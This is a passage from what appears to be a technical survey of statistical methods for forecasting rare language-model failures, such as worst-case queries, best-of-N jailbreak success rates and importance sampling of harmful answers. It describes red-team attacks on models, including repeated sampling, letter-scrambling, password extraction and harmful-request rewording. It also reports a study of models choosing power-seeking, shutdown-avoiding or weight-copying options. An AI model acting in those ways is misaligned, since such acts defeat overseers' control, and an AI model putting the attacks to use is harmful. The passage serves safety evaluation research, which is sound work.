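Papers in this literature use "heavy tail" in different senses. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use it for rewards that cluster near a maximum of 1, which corresponds to a strongly negative ξ in a GPD. They estimate the tail separately for each prompt from roughly the top √N of N responses, only about seven when N is 50, and warn that the estimate can be very noisy in smaller samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* replaces the KL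 penalty with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs more strongly, and proves limits on reward for a class of heavy-tailed distributions.

### Tail averages without ξ

An analyst who only needs to compare models on the observed data can use tail averages and skip the GPD. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) prefer one model to another if its average over the worst fraction p of cases is at least as good for every p. They relax this rule when neither model is better at every p. In a test of 12 models on 5,000 instructions, Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, which counts how often a model beats the others but ignores how badly it fails. It came close to last in the rankings that used the whole distribution. Their toxicity test, with five models and about 200,000 responses from each, is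 weaker evidence for tail averages in particular, because ranking by quantiles gave mostly the same order.

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied tail averages to 11 models and 901 socially sensitive prompts. The worst 5 percent is about 45 prompts per model. Combined harm scores had a ceiling of 1. Ten of the models had tail averages between 0.96 and 1.00, but on the scale −ln(1 − harm) the same ten ranged from 3.5 to 8.4.

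Ranking these models by tail average instead of by mean only swapped Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Abhishek and colleagues present gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as a pair whose order changes, but their figures give the same order under both measures. The tail average is still useful for setting a maximum acceptable level of harm. Abhishek and colleagues also removed each of the three judges in turn and recalculated the ranking, which reversed at most three of the 55 pairs each time.

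*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that estimating a tail average by plain simulation can require many complete runs. When a simulator can restart from a chosen state, the paper's method allocates more samples to the steps whose uncertainty most affects the tail average. Extending a tail average beyond the sampled outcomes requires a tail model.

### A sequence of checks

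The first five checks below follow from the evidence above. The last two are for dependent samples.

| Check | Symptom it catches |
|---|---|
| Before looking at the tail, set a threshold rule and calculate how many effective exceedances the comparison needs | A striking difference from about 100 exceedances |
| Compare extrapolated quantiles with the score's limits, and refit on another scale | A heavy tail in a capped score, or a ξ that changes sign as the threshold rises |
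| Test the fit, then read some of the highest-scoring cases | Several kinds of output in one tail |
| Report ξ and the quantile at every threshold tried | A result that appears at only one threshold |
| Compare the mean and the tail average | A ξ that adds nothing to simpler measures |
| Refit without each cluster, chain, attacker or judge in turn | An estimate that depends on one visit or one person |
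| Forecast a held-out stretch of the run | A fit that works only on its own data |

*Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* notes that the published tables for the Anderson–Darling goodness-of-fit test are valid only for unrounded scores and become less reliable under serial correlation. For harm ratings from 0 to 4, or draws from a chain, the analyst should simulate data with the same rounding and clustering to see how large the test statistic would normally be.

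Leaving out one draw at a time hardly tests a chain, because its near-copies stay in. Suppose four chains together give a Q(1,000) of 4.8 units above u, and refits without each chain in turn give 4.9, 5.0, 4.7 and 3.1. The last chain supplies much of the tail. With m groups, a rough standard error is

√[(m − 1)/m × Σ(refit − mean of the refits)²],

which is 1.3 here. The analyst should run more chains, not discard the unusual one, since it may be the only chain that found a real region of high regret.

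The held-out forecast adapts an idea from *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015), which compares fits from different thresholds by how well they predict omitted observations above a common, higher level. That method leaves out one observation at a time and assumes a random sample. For a chain of 20,000 draws, an analyst could instead fit the first 15,000 and forecast the last 5,000, discarding a stretch of draws at the boundary that is longer than the longest visit to the tail.

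The forecast should be for a level that the held-out stretch can test. About five of 5,000 draws should exceed Q(1,000), but if exceedances come in clusters of eight, there is a 54 percent chance of seeing none. At Q(100), the expected count is 50. The count would fall between 36 and 64 about 95 percent of the time if draws were independent, but the range would widen to 16 to 96 with clusters of eight. A count of 80 would therefore be strong evidence against the fit if draws were independent, but not if exceedances clustered this way.

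Even a successful forecast does not confirm ξ. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that the usual scores for comparing forecasts with outcomes cannot reliably separate one value of ξ from another. Mixing one part in a billion of a heavy-tailed distribution into a light-tailed one makes ξ positive but hardly changes the forecasts at any level a test can reach. Quantiles can be scored, so a held-out stretch of data can support the estimate of Q(100), but it does not test the extrapolation to Q(1 million).

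## Forecasting the worst case in deployment from a small evaluation

Jones and colleagues tested how well forecasts for language models hold far beyond the sample size. They generated 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst query in deployment, and checked the forecast against 10,000 to 90,000 others.

### A line through ten queries

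The method extrapolates the highest elicitation probabilities in five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the evaluation.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Rank the M scores, and estimate that a share i/(M + 1) of all queries score above the i-th highest.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores by least squares.
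5. Set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Along this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time queries become ten times rarer. Suppose the 1-in-100 query has a probability of 10^(−6) and the 1-in-1,000 query has 10^(−4). Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.21, a factor of two-thirds, and the forecast continues at that rate:

| Rarity of the query | −ln p | Probability p |
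|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.14 | 0.0022 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.09 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 1 million (forecast) | 2.73 | 0.065 |

With a single logarithm, the line would multiply p by 100 at each step, giving a probability of 1 for the 1-in-100,000 query and an impossible 100 for the 1-in-a-million query. The second logarithm keeps every forecast below 1.

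The forecast is sensitive to the highest scores. If the 1-in-1,000 query had a probability of 10^(−3) instead of 10^(−4), the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 query would be 0.18. If it had a probability of 10^(−5), the forecast would be 0.0003. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

A straight line here is equivalent to a GPD with ξ = 0 for the score ψ. Extreme value theory also allows other values of ξ, and Jones and colleagues support their choice by analogy with language model training, where prediction error falls roughly as a power of the amount of training. They suggest that searching through more queries for a high probability is a similar kind of optimisation, so −ln p for the best query found may also fall as a power of n.

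### Accuracy on dangerous requests

A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote the queries. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. In most tests, p was the probability that the model would reply with one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. This probability can be computed exactly in a single pass through the model, but it doesn't include other wordings of the same answer.

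Jones and colleagues compared the line with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores ψ and so depends mostly on ordinary queries. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1.7 means being off by a factor of about 50.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
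| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. If the average error of 1.7 covers the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average and account for most of the error. Jones and colleagues separately report that 86 percent of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. Increasing the evaluation from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the line's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, but the log-normal fit's by only 0.08.

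The line's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal fit. The line forecasts Q(n), and even a perfect forecast of Q(n) would be below the worst of n queries about 63 percent of the time, rather than the 50 percent that Jones and colleagues give for an unbiased method. The line therefore tends to overestimate Q(n), which is the safer direction.

Much of the line's error arises because the ten highest-scoring queries vary by chance from one evaluation set to another. When the researchers averaged the forecasts of behaviour frequency over many evaluation sets, the line's error halved to 0.38, while the log-normal's fell only from 3.66 to 3.45. A developer with only one evaluation set cannot reduce the error this way.

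A smaller experiment came closer to measuring harm. The researchers sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries, and counted a response as harmful if it contained a key term from the answer. They kept only topics on which no query in an initial 100 had a probability of 0.5 or more of producing a harmful response. Forecasts of the worst query's risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest probability in the evaluation. When the worst query's probability passed 0.5 only in deployment, the forecast put it above 0.5 in 75 percent of cases.

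These deployments had at most 10,000 queries, yet each topic took at least a million responses. With 100 responses per query, most probabilities far below 1 percent are also estimated as zero, where ψ is not finite. The method therefore needs either behaviours that are fairly common on the riskiest queries or a way to estimate each query's probability with less compute.

### Misaligned choices and red-team budgets

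The researchers also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned action. They wrote 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and copying the model's weights or other important information to an outside system. One question asks whether the model would rather analyse a government agency's existing policies or create new ones. Here a "query" was a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), and p was the probability of the misaligned answer. They generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, law and medicine.

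The line's average error for the highest probability on a question was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. Its advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the evaluation had a probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. In those cases, the average error was 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the log-normal fit. For scores that combined ten questions, the log-normal fit had a slightly lower average error, at 0.06 against 0.07. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does when it can respond freely.

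A third experiment used the forecasts to allocate a red-teaming budget. To find the single most effective query, a red team can generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. The researchers compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that a Sonnet query cost 10 to 100 times as much. They used 100 to 1,000 examples to forecast how effective each model's best query would be.

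Across 223 combinations of budget, price and sample size, the forecast picked the better model 63 percent of the time. Always choosing the model that won more often would have been right 54 percent of the time. When the two best queries differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79 percent of the time. In one case, it correctly picked Haiku even though Sonnet's queries started out better and improved faster, because the budget bought ten times as many Haiku queries.

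### Why the forecasts miss

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of such a forecast into parts:

forecast − highest deployment score ≈ rank noise + curvature − effect of missing kinds.

Rank noise would remain even if the tail were exactly straight. The highest of 1,000 scores might be a 1-in-500 score in one sample and a 1-in-5,000 score in another, but the fit treats both as 1-in-1,001 scores. When the line is fitted to ten points, this noise also biases the forecast upward. If the tail is straight and the deployment is 100 times as large as the evaluation, the average forecast equals the expected worst score for a deployment 4.6 times the actual size, such as 460,000 queries instead of 100,000. This bias may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34 percent of the time.

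The bias arises partly because, on a logarithmic scale, the estimate i/(M + 1) makes the top scores look less rare than they are on average. The method also regresses rarity on score instead of score on rarity, which makes the line steeper. Other estimates of rarity can remove the bias but not the random error. With 44 evaluation cases and 891 deployment cases, the typical error is as large as the error from misjudging the deployment size by a factor of about 25. Even the best forecast that scales with the same ten scores would have a typical error equivalent to misjudging the deployment size by a factor of nearly ten.

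The fitted line will be too low if the tail of ψ is heavier than exponential, and too high if it is lighter. Fitting more points reduces the noise but can add bias, just as lowering a GPD threshold does. In a test that scored chatbot replies by how improbable their text was, going from 10 points to 500 made the average error about six times as large.

The last term arises when the evaluation lacks a rare, high-scoring kind of case. If a fraction ε of cases are of this kind, the chance that an evaluation of M cases has none and a deployment of n cases has at least one is about

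e^(−Mε) × (1 − e^(−nε)).

In the grid task with rare layouts full of traps, this is 82 percent. The forecast then describes only the ordinary layouts. A GPD with an estimated ξ can fit a curved tail, but it cannot account for a kind of case absent from the data.

Forecasts can also be wrong because the evaluation and deployment distributions differ. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common overall measures and still have very different extreme quantiles. A bound on how much the distributions differ in the tail is more useful. If a developer can argue that deployment queries are at most ρ times as likely as evaluation queries to exceed any given high score, they can allow for the shift by forecasting for ρn queries instead of n, although the forecast will still be noisy.

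### Toxic prompts and eleven models

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They used 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The eleven models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

With 44 prompts in the evaluation, the median forecast for each of the eleven models was too low at some of the deployment sizes tested. At the deployment size where the forecast for each model was worst, the actual highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. This factor did not vary consistently with model size. Among the Gemma 3 models, it was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

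These worst cases come from small evaluations, and the direction of the error can change with more data. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-0.6B with a similar score, the deployment was always ten times as large as the evaluation. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A developer therefore cannot correct the forecast with a fixed safety margin learned at another sample size. The researchers suspect that the scores flatten near an upper limit, but their further checks did not confirm this.

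### Training a model to fail predictably

If scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecast from common inputs will be reliable. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecasting method. At each training step, they randomly split a set of cases into a small evaluation and a large simulated deployment. They fit the forecasting line to the ten highest evaluation scores, measure its squared error on the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model's weights to reduce that error. A penalty discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

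Making the model more dangerous can also improve the forecast. In early runs that let scores rise, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure on new cases rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore ignores any part of an adjustment that would raise a case's risk score. Some scores can still rise because all cases share the same weights.

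The main language-model test was a game in which Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. A prompt's elicitation probability was the probability that the model's next token would be the password. About 0.3 percent of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model, so an evaluation of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

The other main test used regret on the grid task. A policy has ten moves to reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid, with a penalty for each trap it enters. The grid is small enough to compute the policy's regret on each layout exactly, and the line extrapolates that regret without logarithms. Each layout is a separate case in deployment, so the worst regret among n layouts is a meaningful target.

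The table shows the factor by which squared forecast error fell on new passwords and layouts. Direct training lowers the risk scores (or raises the reward), and calibration adjusts the forecasts with a linear correction learned from the training cases.

| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Training for forecastability | 60 | 14 |
| The same, with calibration | 75 | 52 |
| Direct training | below 6 | 15 |
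| The same, with calibration | below 6 | 26 |
| Calibration alone | below 6 | 6 |

In the password game, the typical error fell from a factor of nearly 60 to less than 2. The 60-fold figure in the table is an average over ten runs, and the median was 46. Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

In the gridworld, training for forecastability was no better than direct training for forecasting until the researchers added calibration, but it did improve the policy more. The worst regret on new layouts fell by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for direct training. Average reward on the training layouts rose by 27 percent, compared with 18 percent.

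Regret can rarely be computed exactly outside such small problems. One variant instead scored each layout by the reward from sampled runs. This reduced the forecast error by a factor of 6.5 with one run per layout and 29.7 with 16 runs. But with one run per layout, the policy's average reward also fell from 0.76 to 0.16, so a policy can become easier to forecast while getting much worse at its task.

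### What this training cannot ensure

A model could lower its password score without becoming safer, because the score covers only the first token of the reply and the model could leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies each from the original and trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original version leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token. The trained version leaked it in none. This rules out frequent leaks on those prompts, but the trained version could still leak the password on rare occasions.

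The first training runs on toxic prompts all improved the forecast, but the models tested afterwards could no longer hold a conversation and mostly replied with asterisks. The penalty meant to preserve ordinary behaviour acted on the token before the model's private reasoning, when it should have acted on the first token of the reply.

A gentler version corrected this and limited how far training could move the scores. It reduced the squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2, improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts, and left 79 of 80 ordinary replies normal. This smaller gain may be more useful to a developer who wants to forecast an existing model's risk, because earlier tests of the model are more likely to remain valid.

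The training also requires risk scores for deployment-sized sets of cases, including the rare kinds. It makes most sense when a developer needs many forecasts from small evaluations and can run a few large ones for training. The researchers tested it on new examples of the kinds of cases used in training. In one experiment, training reduced the error by a factor of 59 even though the evaluation contained only mild prompts and the deployment contained harsher ones, but the training data had the same split. The results don't show whether training would help with a kind of attack that nobody anticipated. The largest model the researchers trained had 8 billion parameters.

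### Many attempts at the same request

An attacker can also repeat one request until it works. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in N attempts. They assume that each request has a fixed probability of success per attempt, and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution across requests.

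A request with success probability s survives N attempts with probability (1 − s)^N. Averaging this over a beta distribution with parameters α and β (this α is not the quantile level used earlier) gives, for large N,

share of requests not yet broken ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter α depends on how many requests have a success probability close to zero. If there are many, α is small and the unbroken share falls slowly. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α means risk grows rapidly, but their formula implies the opposite.

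They estimate α by maximum likelihood from the number of successes for each request, which allows for the chance that a vulnerable request had no successes in the test. The most accurate version of their forecast starts from the share already broken after 100 attempts:

unbroken share after N attempts = unbroken share after 100 × (100/N)^α.

If 60 percent of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the share that has not yet succeeded falls from 40 percent to 20 percent by 1,000 attempts, so the forecast success rate is 80 percent.

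They tested this on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The comparison method had an error of 12.04 points. It treats each observed success rate as exact, so it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts can never succeed.

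The largest error was 6 points, for an attack that randomly changes letters and capitalisation. After 1,000 attempts, this attack broke GPT-4.1-mini on 88.6 percent of requests, compared with a forecast of 82.5 percent. In five of the 12 settings, the true rate was above 98 percent, where a forecast has little room to be too low. With only 40 of the requests, the average error rose to 2.9 points. The test also extrapolated only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

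The two approaches use opposite ends of the distribution of success probabilities. The line through ten queries uses the highest probabilities to forecast the most dangerous new query. Feng and colleagues need the lowest probabilities, because the requests still unbroken after 1,000 attempts are the hardest. A good fit for one purpose is therefore not evidence that the same curve will work for the other.

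The confidence interval includes the uncertainty in α but not in the success rate after 100 attempts. That is reasonable for the same 159 requests. For a new set of 159 requests, a success rate of 60 percent would have a standard error of about four percentage points, even if the forecast were perfect.

### Independence and grouped queries

| Method | Independence assumption |
|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Evaluation and deployment queries are independent draws from one distribution. |
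| Schwarzer and Niekum | Their error analysis makes the same assumption. Their training can use different evaluation and deployment distributions if it has samples of both. |
| Feng and colleagues | Requests are independent draws from a beta distribution, and attempts at one request are independent given its success probability. |

An attacker who learns from each refusal violates the last assumption, because the success probability changes between attempts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attackers also violate the first, because their queries no longer come from the distribution used in the evaluation.

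Grouped queries are a problem even without an adaptive attacker. Suppose a team writes 1,000 queries by making ten variants of each of 100 templates. If variants of the same template score alike, the ten highest scores may come from only one or two templates. The line is then fitted to ten points that carry only as much information as one or two independent points, and the forecast can be too high or too low.

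In the tail described earlier, the 1-in-100,000 query has a probability of 0.017. If all ten top queries are variants of one template, their probabilities might lie evenly along a line from 0.00008 to 0.00012. That line barely rises, so the forecast is too low, at 0.00026. If the top five instead come from a template with a probability of 10^(−4) and the next five from one with 10^(−6), the line rises too fast and the forecast is too high, at 0.30. The ordinary error formula for a fitted line would not reveal either mistake, because it treats the ten points as independent.

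Grouping also makes the evaluation more likely to miss a rare kind of query. If one template in 500 is dangerous, a sample of 100 templates has an 82 percent chance of including no dangerous ones, compared with 14 percent for a sample of 1,000 independent queries.

The tests in these papers provide little evidence about this problem. Jones and colleagues generated their system prompts in groups of 35, one group for each combination of field, tone, level of detail and use of examples. They divided the prompts at random between evaluation and deployment. With 21 fields and evaluations of up to 1,000 prompts, the larger evaluations would almost always contain every field that appeared in deployment. A harder test would hold out whole fields or templates and forecast the results for those. A team with grouped queries can at least record which template produced each of the ten highest scores and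 refit the line without each template in turn. If the forecast changes by orders of magnitude, the team needs more templates.

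## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the sample

Extrapolating from high scores requires cases that come close to failing. When a test contains none, the analyst can sample in a way that makes failures more common, then correct the estimate. Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which failures are common and weights each draw by how much more or less likely it is under the original distribution. Multilevel splitting divides the path to failure into stages, estimates the probability of reaching each stage from the one before, and multiplies these probabilities. Both methods can estimate probabilities far too small for plain sampling to measure, but only for kinds of failure that the sampler finds.

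### Reweighting the draws

Let p(x) be the probability that the tested model gives response x, and let h(x) be 1 if the response is a failure and 0 if it is not. The failure probability P is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all responses. Let q(x) be the probability of the same response under another model, called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

P = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

This is an average over draws from the proposal in which each failure counts with weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The analyst draws N responses from the proposal, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by N. The estimate is unbiased if the proposal gives every possible failure a positive probability. Its variance is

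(1/N) × [Σ h(x)p(x)²/q(x) − P²].

Suppose a model answers a request harmfully with probability 0.0001 and otherwise refuses. The proposal, a less safe variant of the model, answers harmfully half the time. A harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 48 of 100 draws from the variant are harmful, the estimate is 48 × 0.0002/100, or 0.000096. The relative standard error is about 10 percent. Plain sampling would need a million draws for the same precision.

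Suppose there are two kinds of harmful answer, A and B, each with probability 0.00005. The variant gives A half the time but B only once in 100,000 draws, so A has a weight of 0.0001 and B has a weight of 5. In 1,000 draws, there is a 99 percent chance that B never appears. The estimate is then about half the true value, with an apparent standard error of only 3 percent. In the other 1 percent of tests, a single B makes the estimate about 50 times too high. The estimator is still unbiased, which means only that its average over many such tests is correct.

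| Source of the draws | Variance of one draw | Draws needed for a 10 percent error |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 10^(−4) | 1 million |
| Variant that gives A and B a quarter of the time each | 10^(−8) | 100 |
| Variant that gives A half the time and B once in 100,000 | 2.5 × 10^(−4) | 2.5 million |

A poor proposal can therefore be worse than using none. If the variant never produced B, no number of draws would correct the estimate.

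Reweighting also does not correct the judge's errors. In the first example, a refusal has a weight of 0.9999/0.5, or about 2, which is 10,000 times the weight of a harmful answer. If the judge mistakes one refusal in 1,000 draws for a harmful answer, the estimate rises by 0.002, or 20 times the true failure probability. Reviewers should check the flagged responses with the largest weights first.

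### When a few weights dominate

For a language model, the weight of a response is a product of ratios, one for each token. Small differences between the two models multiply over a long response, until a few responses carry nearly all the weight. Statisticians call this weight degeneracy. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 3 after 100 tokens. The effective sample size (ESS) is then N × e^(−9), which is about 1 for 10,000 responses.

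The usual estimate of the ESS from the weights is

ESS = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²,

the same formula that discounts clusters of unequal size. As with a chain, the answer depends on the quantity of interest. For a failure probability, the sums should include only the failures, and the relative standard error is then about √(1/ESS − 1/N). In the first example, 50 failures with equal weights in 100 draws give √(0.02 − 0.01), or 10 percent. Including the refusals would also give an ESS of about 50, but that figure describes averages over all the model's responses, and the 100 draws measure the failure probability as well as a million plain ones would.

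The estimated ESS can be far too high, because the largest weights may not have appeared yet. In the 100-token example, half of the mean squared weight comes from weights that occur about once in a billion draws.

The Pareto-k diagnostic checks for this problem by fitting a GPD to the largest weights. Its k is the fitted shape parameter, written ξ here. If ξ is below 0.5, the weights have finite variance and the usual error formula applies. Convergence slows as ξ rises, and a common rule treats estimates with ξ above 0.7 as unreliable. Software typically fits about the 3√N largest weights, which is 95 when N is 1,000. With so few weights, the standard error of a ξ near 0.5 is about 0.15, so the diagnostic can hardly distinguish a safe value from a dangerous one without many more responses.

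Neither check would detect the missing answers in the example with A and B. In 99 percent of tests, every failure is an A and all the failures have the same weight, so the ESS is at its maximum and the weights have no tail to fit.

### Harmful answers to a fixed request

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities for the 313 harmful requests described earlier. Repeated sampling had raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer from 1.6 to 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.0 to 27.1 percent for Phi-4 and from 0.3 to 17.9 percent for Olmo-3-7B.

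Their proposal distribution was a less safe variant of each model, adjusted to stay close to the original. One adjustment lets the original model finish a response that the variant began, so that only the opening tokens affect the weight. Another mixes the two models' probabilities at every token. With equal mixing, the ratio of the original's probability to the mixture's can't exceed 2 for any token, but the product of these ratios over 100 tokens can still reach 2^100. Picking one of the two models at random, with equal probability, for each whole response would cap the weight at 2. They used a tenth of the requests to try to find the settings that brought the proposal closest to the ideal one, which would draw only failures, in proportion to their probability under the original model.

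With 1,000 draws per request, most reweighted estimates agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000 draws. Overall, reweighting matched brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For two milder problems, flattery and invented facts, it was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger where the behaviour was rarer.

The comparison provides little evidence about the rarest failures, because it excludes requests for which brute force found no harmful answer. These make up 26 percent of requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82 percent for Olmo-3-7B. The exclusion also biases the brute-force estimates upward for the rare cases that remain. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10 percent chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 samples, and when it does, the brute-force estimate is at least ten times too high. A correct importance-sampling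 estimate would then look too low. Angell and colleagues do not report the ESS of the weights or the Pareto-k diagnostic, which would have been most useful where brute force could not check the result.

They also estimated probabilities for 25 harmless-looking rewrites of each of 309 requests. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewrite. The first figure depends entirely on the weights and is too small for any feasible brute-force run to confirm. The second is probably too high, because it is the highest of 25 noisy estimates. But ordinary sampling confirmed that wording has an effect. In a subset of the requests, 5 percent of the originals produced a harmful answer in 100 samples from Phi-4, compared with 31 percent of their worst rewrites.

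The final experiment used these estimates to forecast the worst query among "unseen" ones. Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30 percent of the 7,725 rewrites to evaluation and 70 percent to deployment. They don't mention keeping rewrites of the same request together. Under a random split, the chance that all 25 rewrites of a request fall in the same set is about 0.7^25, or 1 in 7,500, so almost certainly every request appeared in both sets. The good forecasts therefore show that the method can predict new wordings of familiar requests. Testing it on new requests would require holding out all 25 rewrites of a request together. The forecast also used the observed distribution without a tail model, so it would give zero probability to any level above the highest estimate in the evaluation set.

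### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

Importance sampling uses only the original model and the variant. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri also use blends of the two. Each blend combines the two models' next-token scores in a proportion set by α, which runs from 0 (the variant) to 1 (the original). Pernice and Aranguri measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate wherever the rate is below 50 percent, and extend the line to α = 1. This method needs no importance weights, so weight degeneracy cannot occur, but it assumes that the relationship stays linear beyond the fitted range.

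Suppose a blend complies 40 percent of the time at α = 0.5 and 4 percent of the time at 0.6. If the rate keeps falling tenfold with each step of 0.1, the forecast for the original, at α = 1, is 4 in a million. With 100 runs at each setting, the second rate could easily have been measured as 2 or 6 percent, which would change the forecast to about 1 in 8 million or 1 in 33,000. Pernice and Aranguri space their settings 0.05 apart and fit all the usable ones, which makes the line somewhat more stable. They also stop at the first setting with no compliant runs, so the last setting they fit always has at least one. This tends to make its estimated rate too high and the line too flat.

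The method was tested on Qwen 3 4B with requests that drew no compliance in 100 runs. The task was to separate the requests that drew at least one compliant answer in 100,000 runs from those that drew none. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen request from the first group above one from the second. The extrapolation needed up to 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling to reach the same AUROC, and it beat importance sampling.

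AUROC measures only how well the forecasts rank requests, so it would be unchanged if every forecast were 100 times too low. The groups are also imperfect, since a request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 37 percent chance of landing in the group with no observed failures. Pernice and Aranguri compared their method with importance sampling that drew from the variant alone, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues used to bring the proposal closer to the original. The method looks useful for deciding which requests deserve more testing, but less reliable for estimating failure rates. Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere. It would fail, for instance, if the original model had a rare failure that the variant did not make more common.

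### Rare inputs to small transformers

The two previous methods hold the prompt fixed and vary the response. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the opposite case, where the input is random and the model always picks its top-scoring token. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code or Spanish text, with every token drawn independently. As a harmless stand-in for a failure, they used the model picking a particular target token. For each combination of model and input type, they chose 256 target tokens whose probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion samples, were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimator could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for plain sampling to find most targets even once.

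"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two kinds of estimator, importance sampling and activation extrapolation. Both importance samplers search for inputs that raise the target token's score. The simpler one adjusts the probabilities at each position separately, while the other runs an MCMC chain over whole inputs and can find combinations of tokens that matter together. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find an input that produces the target. It records the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on ordinary inputs and uses them to estimate how often the model would output the target. The better version splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 samples yield about 4 billion artificial ones. The simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the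 target's score and the highest score.

Both importance samplers beat both forms of activation extrapolation. All four methods beat plain sampling, though the bell-curve extrapolation barely did. The position-by-position sampler did better on smaller models and the MCMC sampler on larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

The ranking of methods depends on how estimates are scored. Wu and Hilton used the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q here is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities. A developer facing a real failure has no known probabilities to fit the formula to. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events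 in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the benchmark without the adjustment and found that the importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest targets. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

### Climbing a ladder of thresholds

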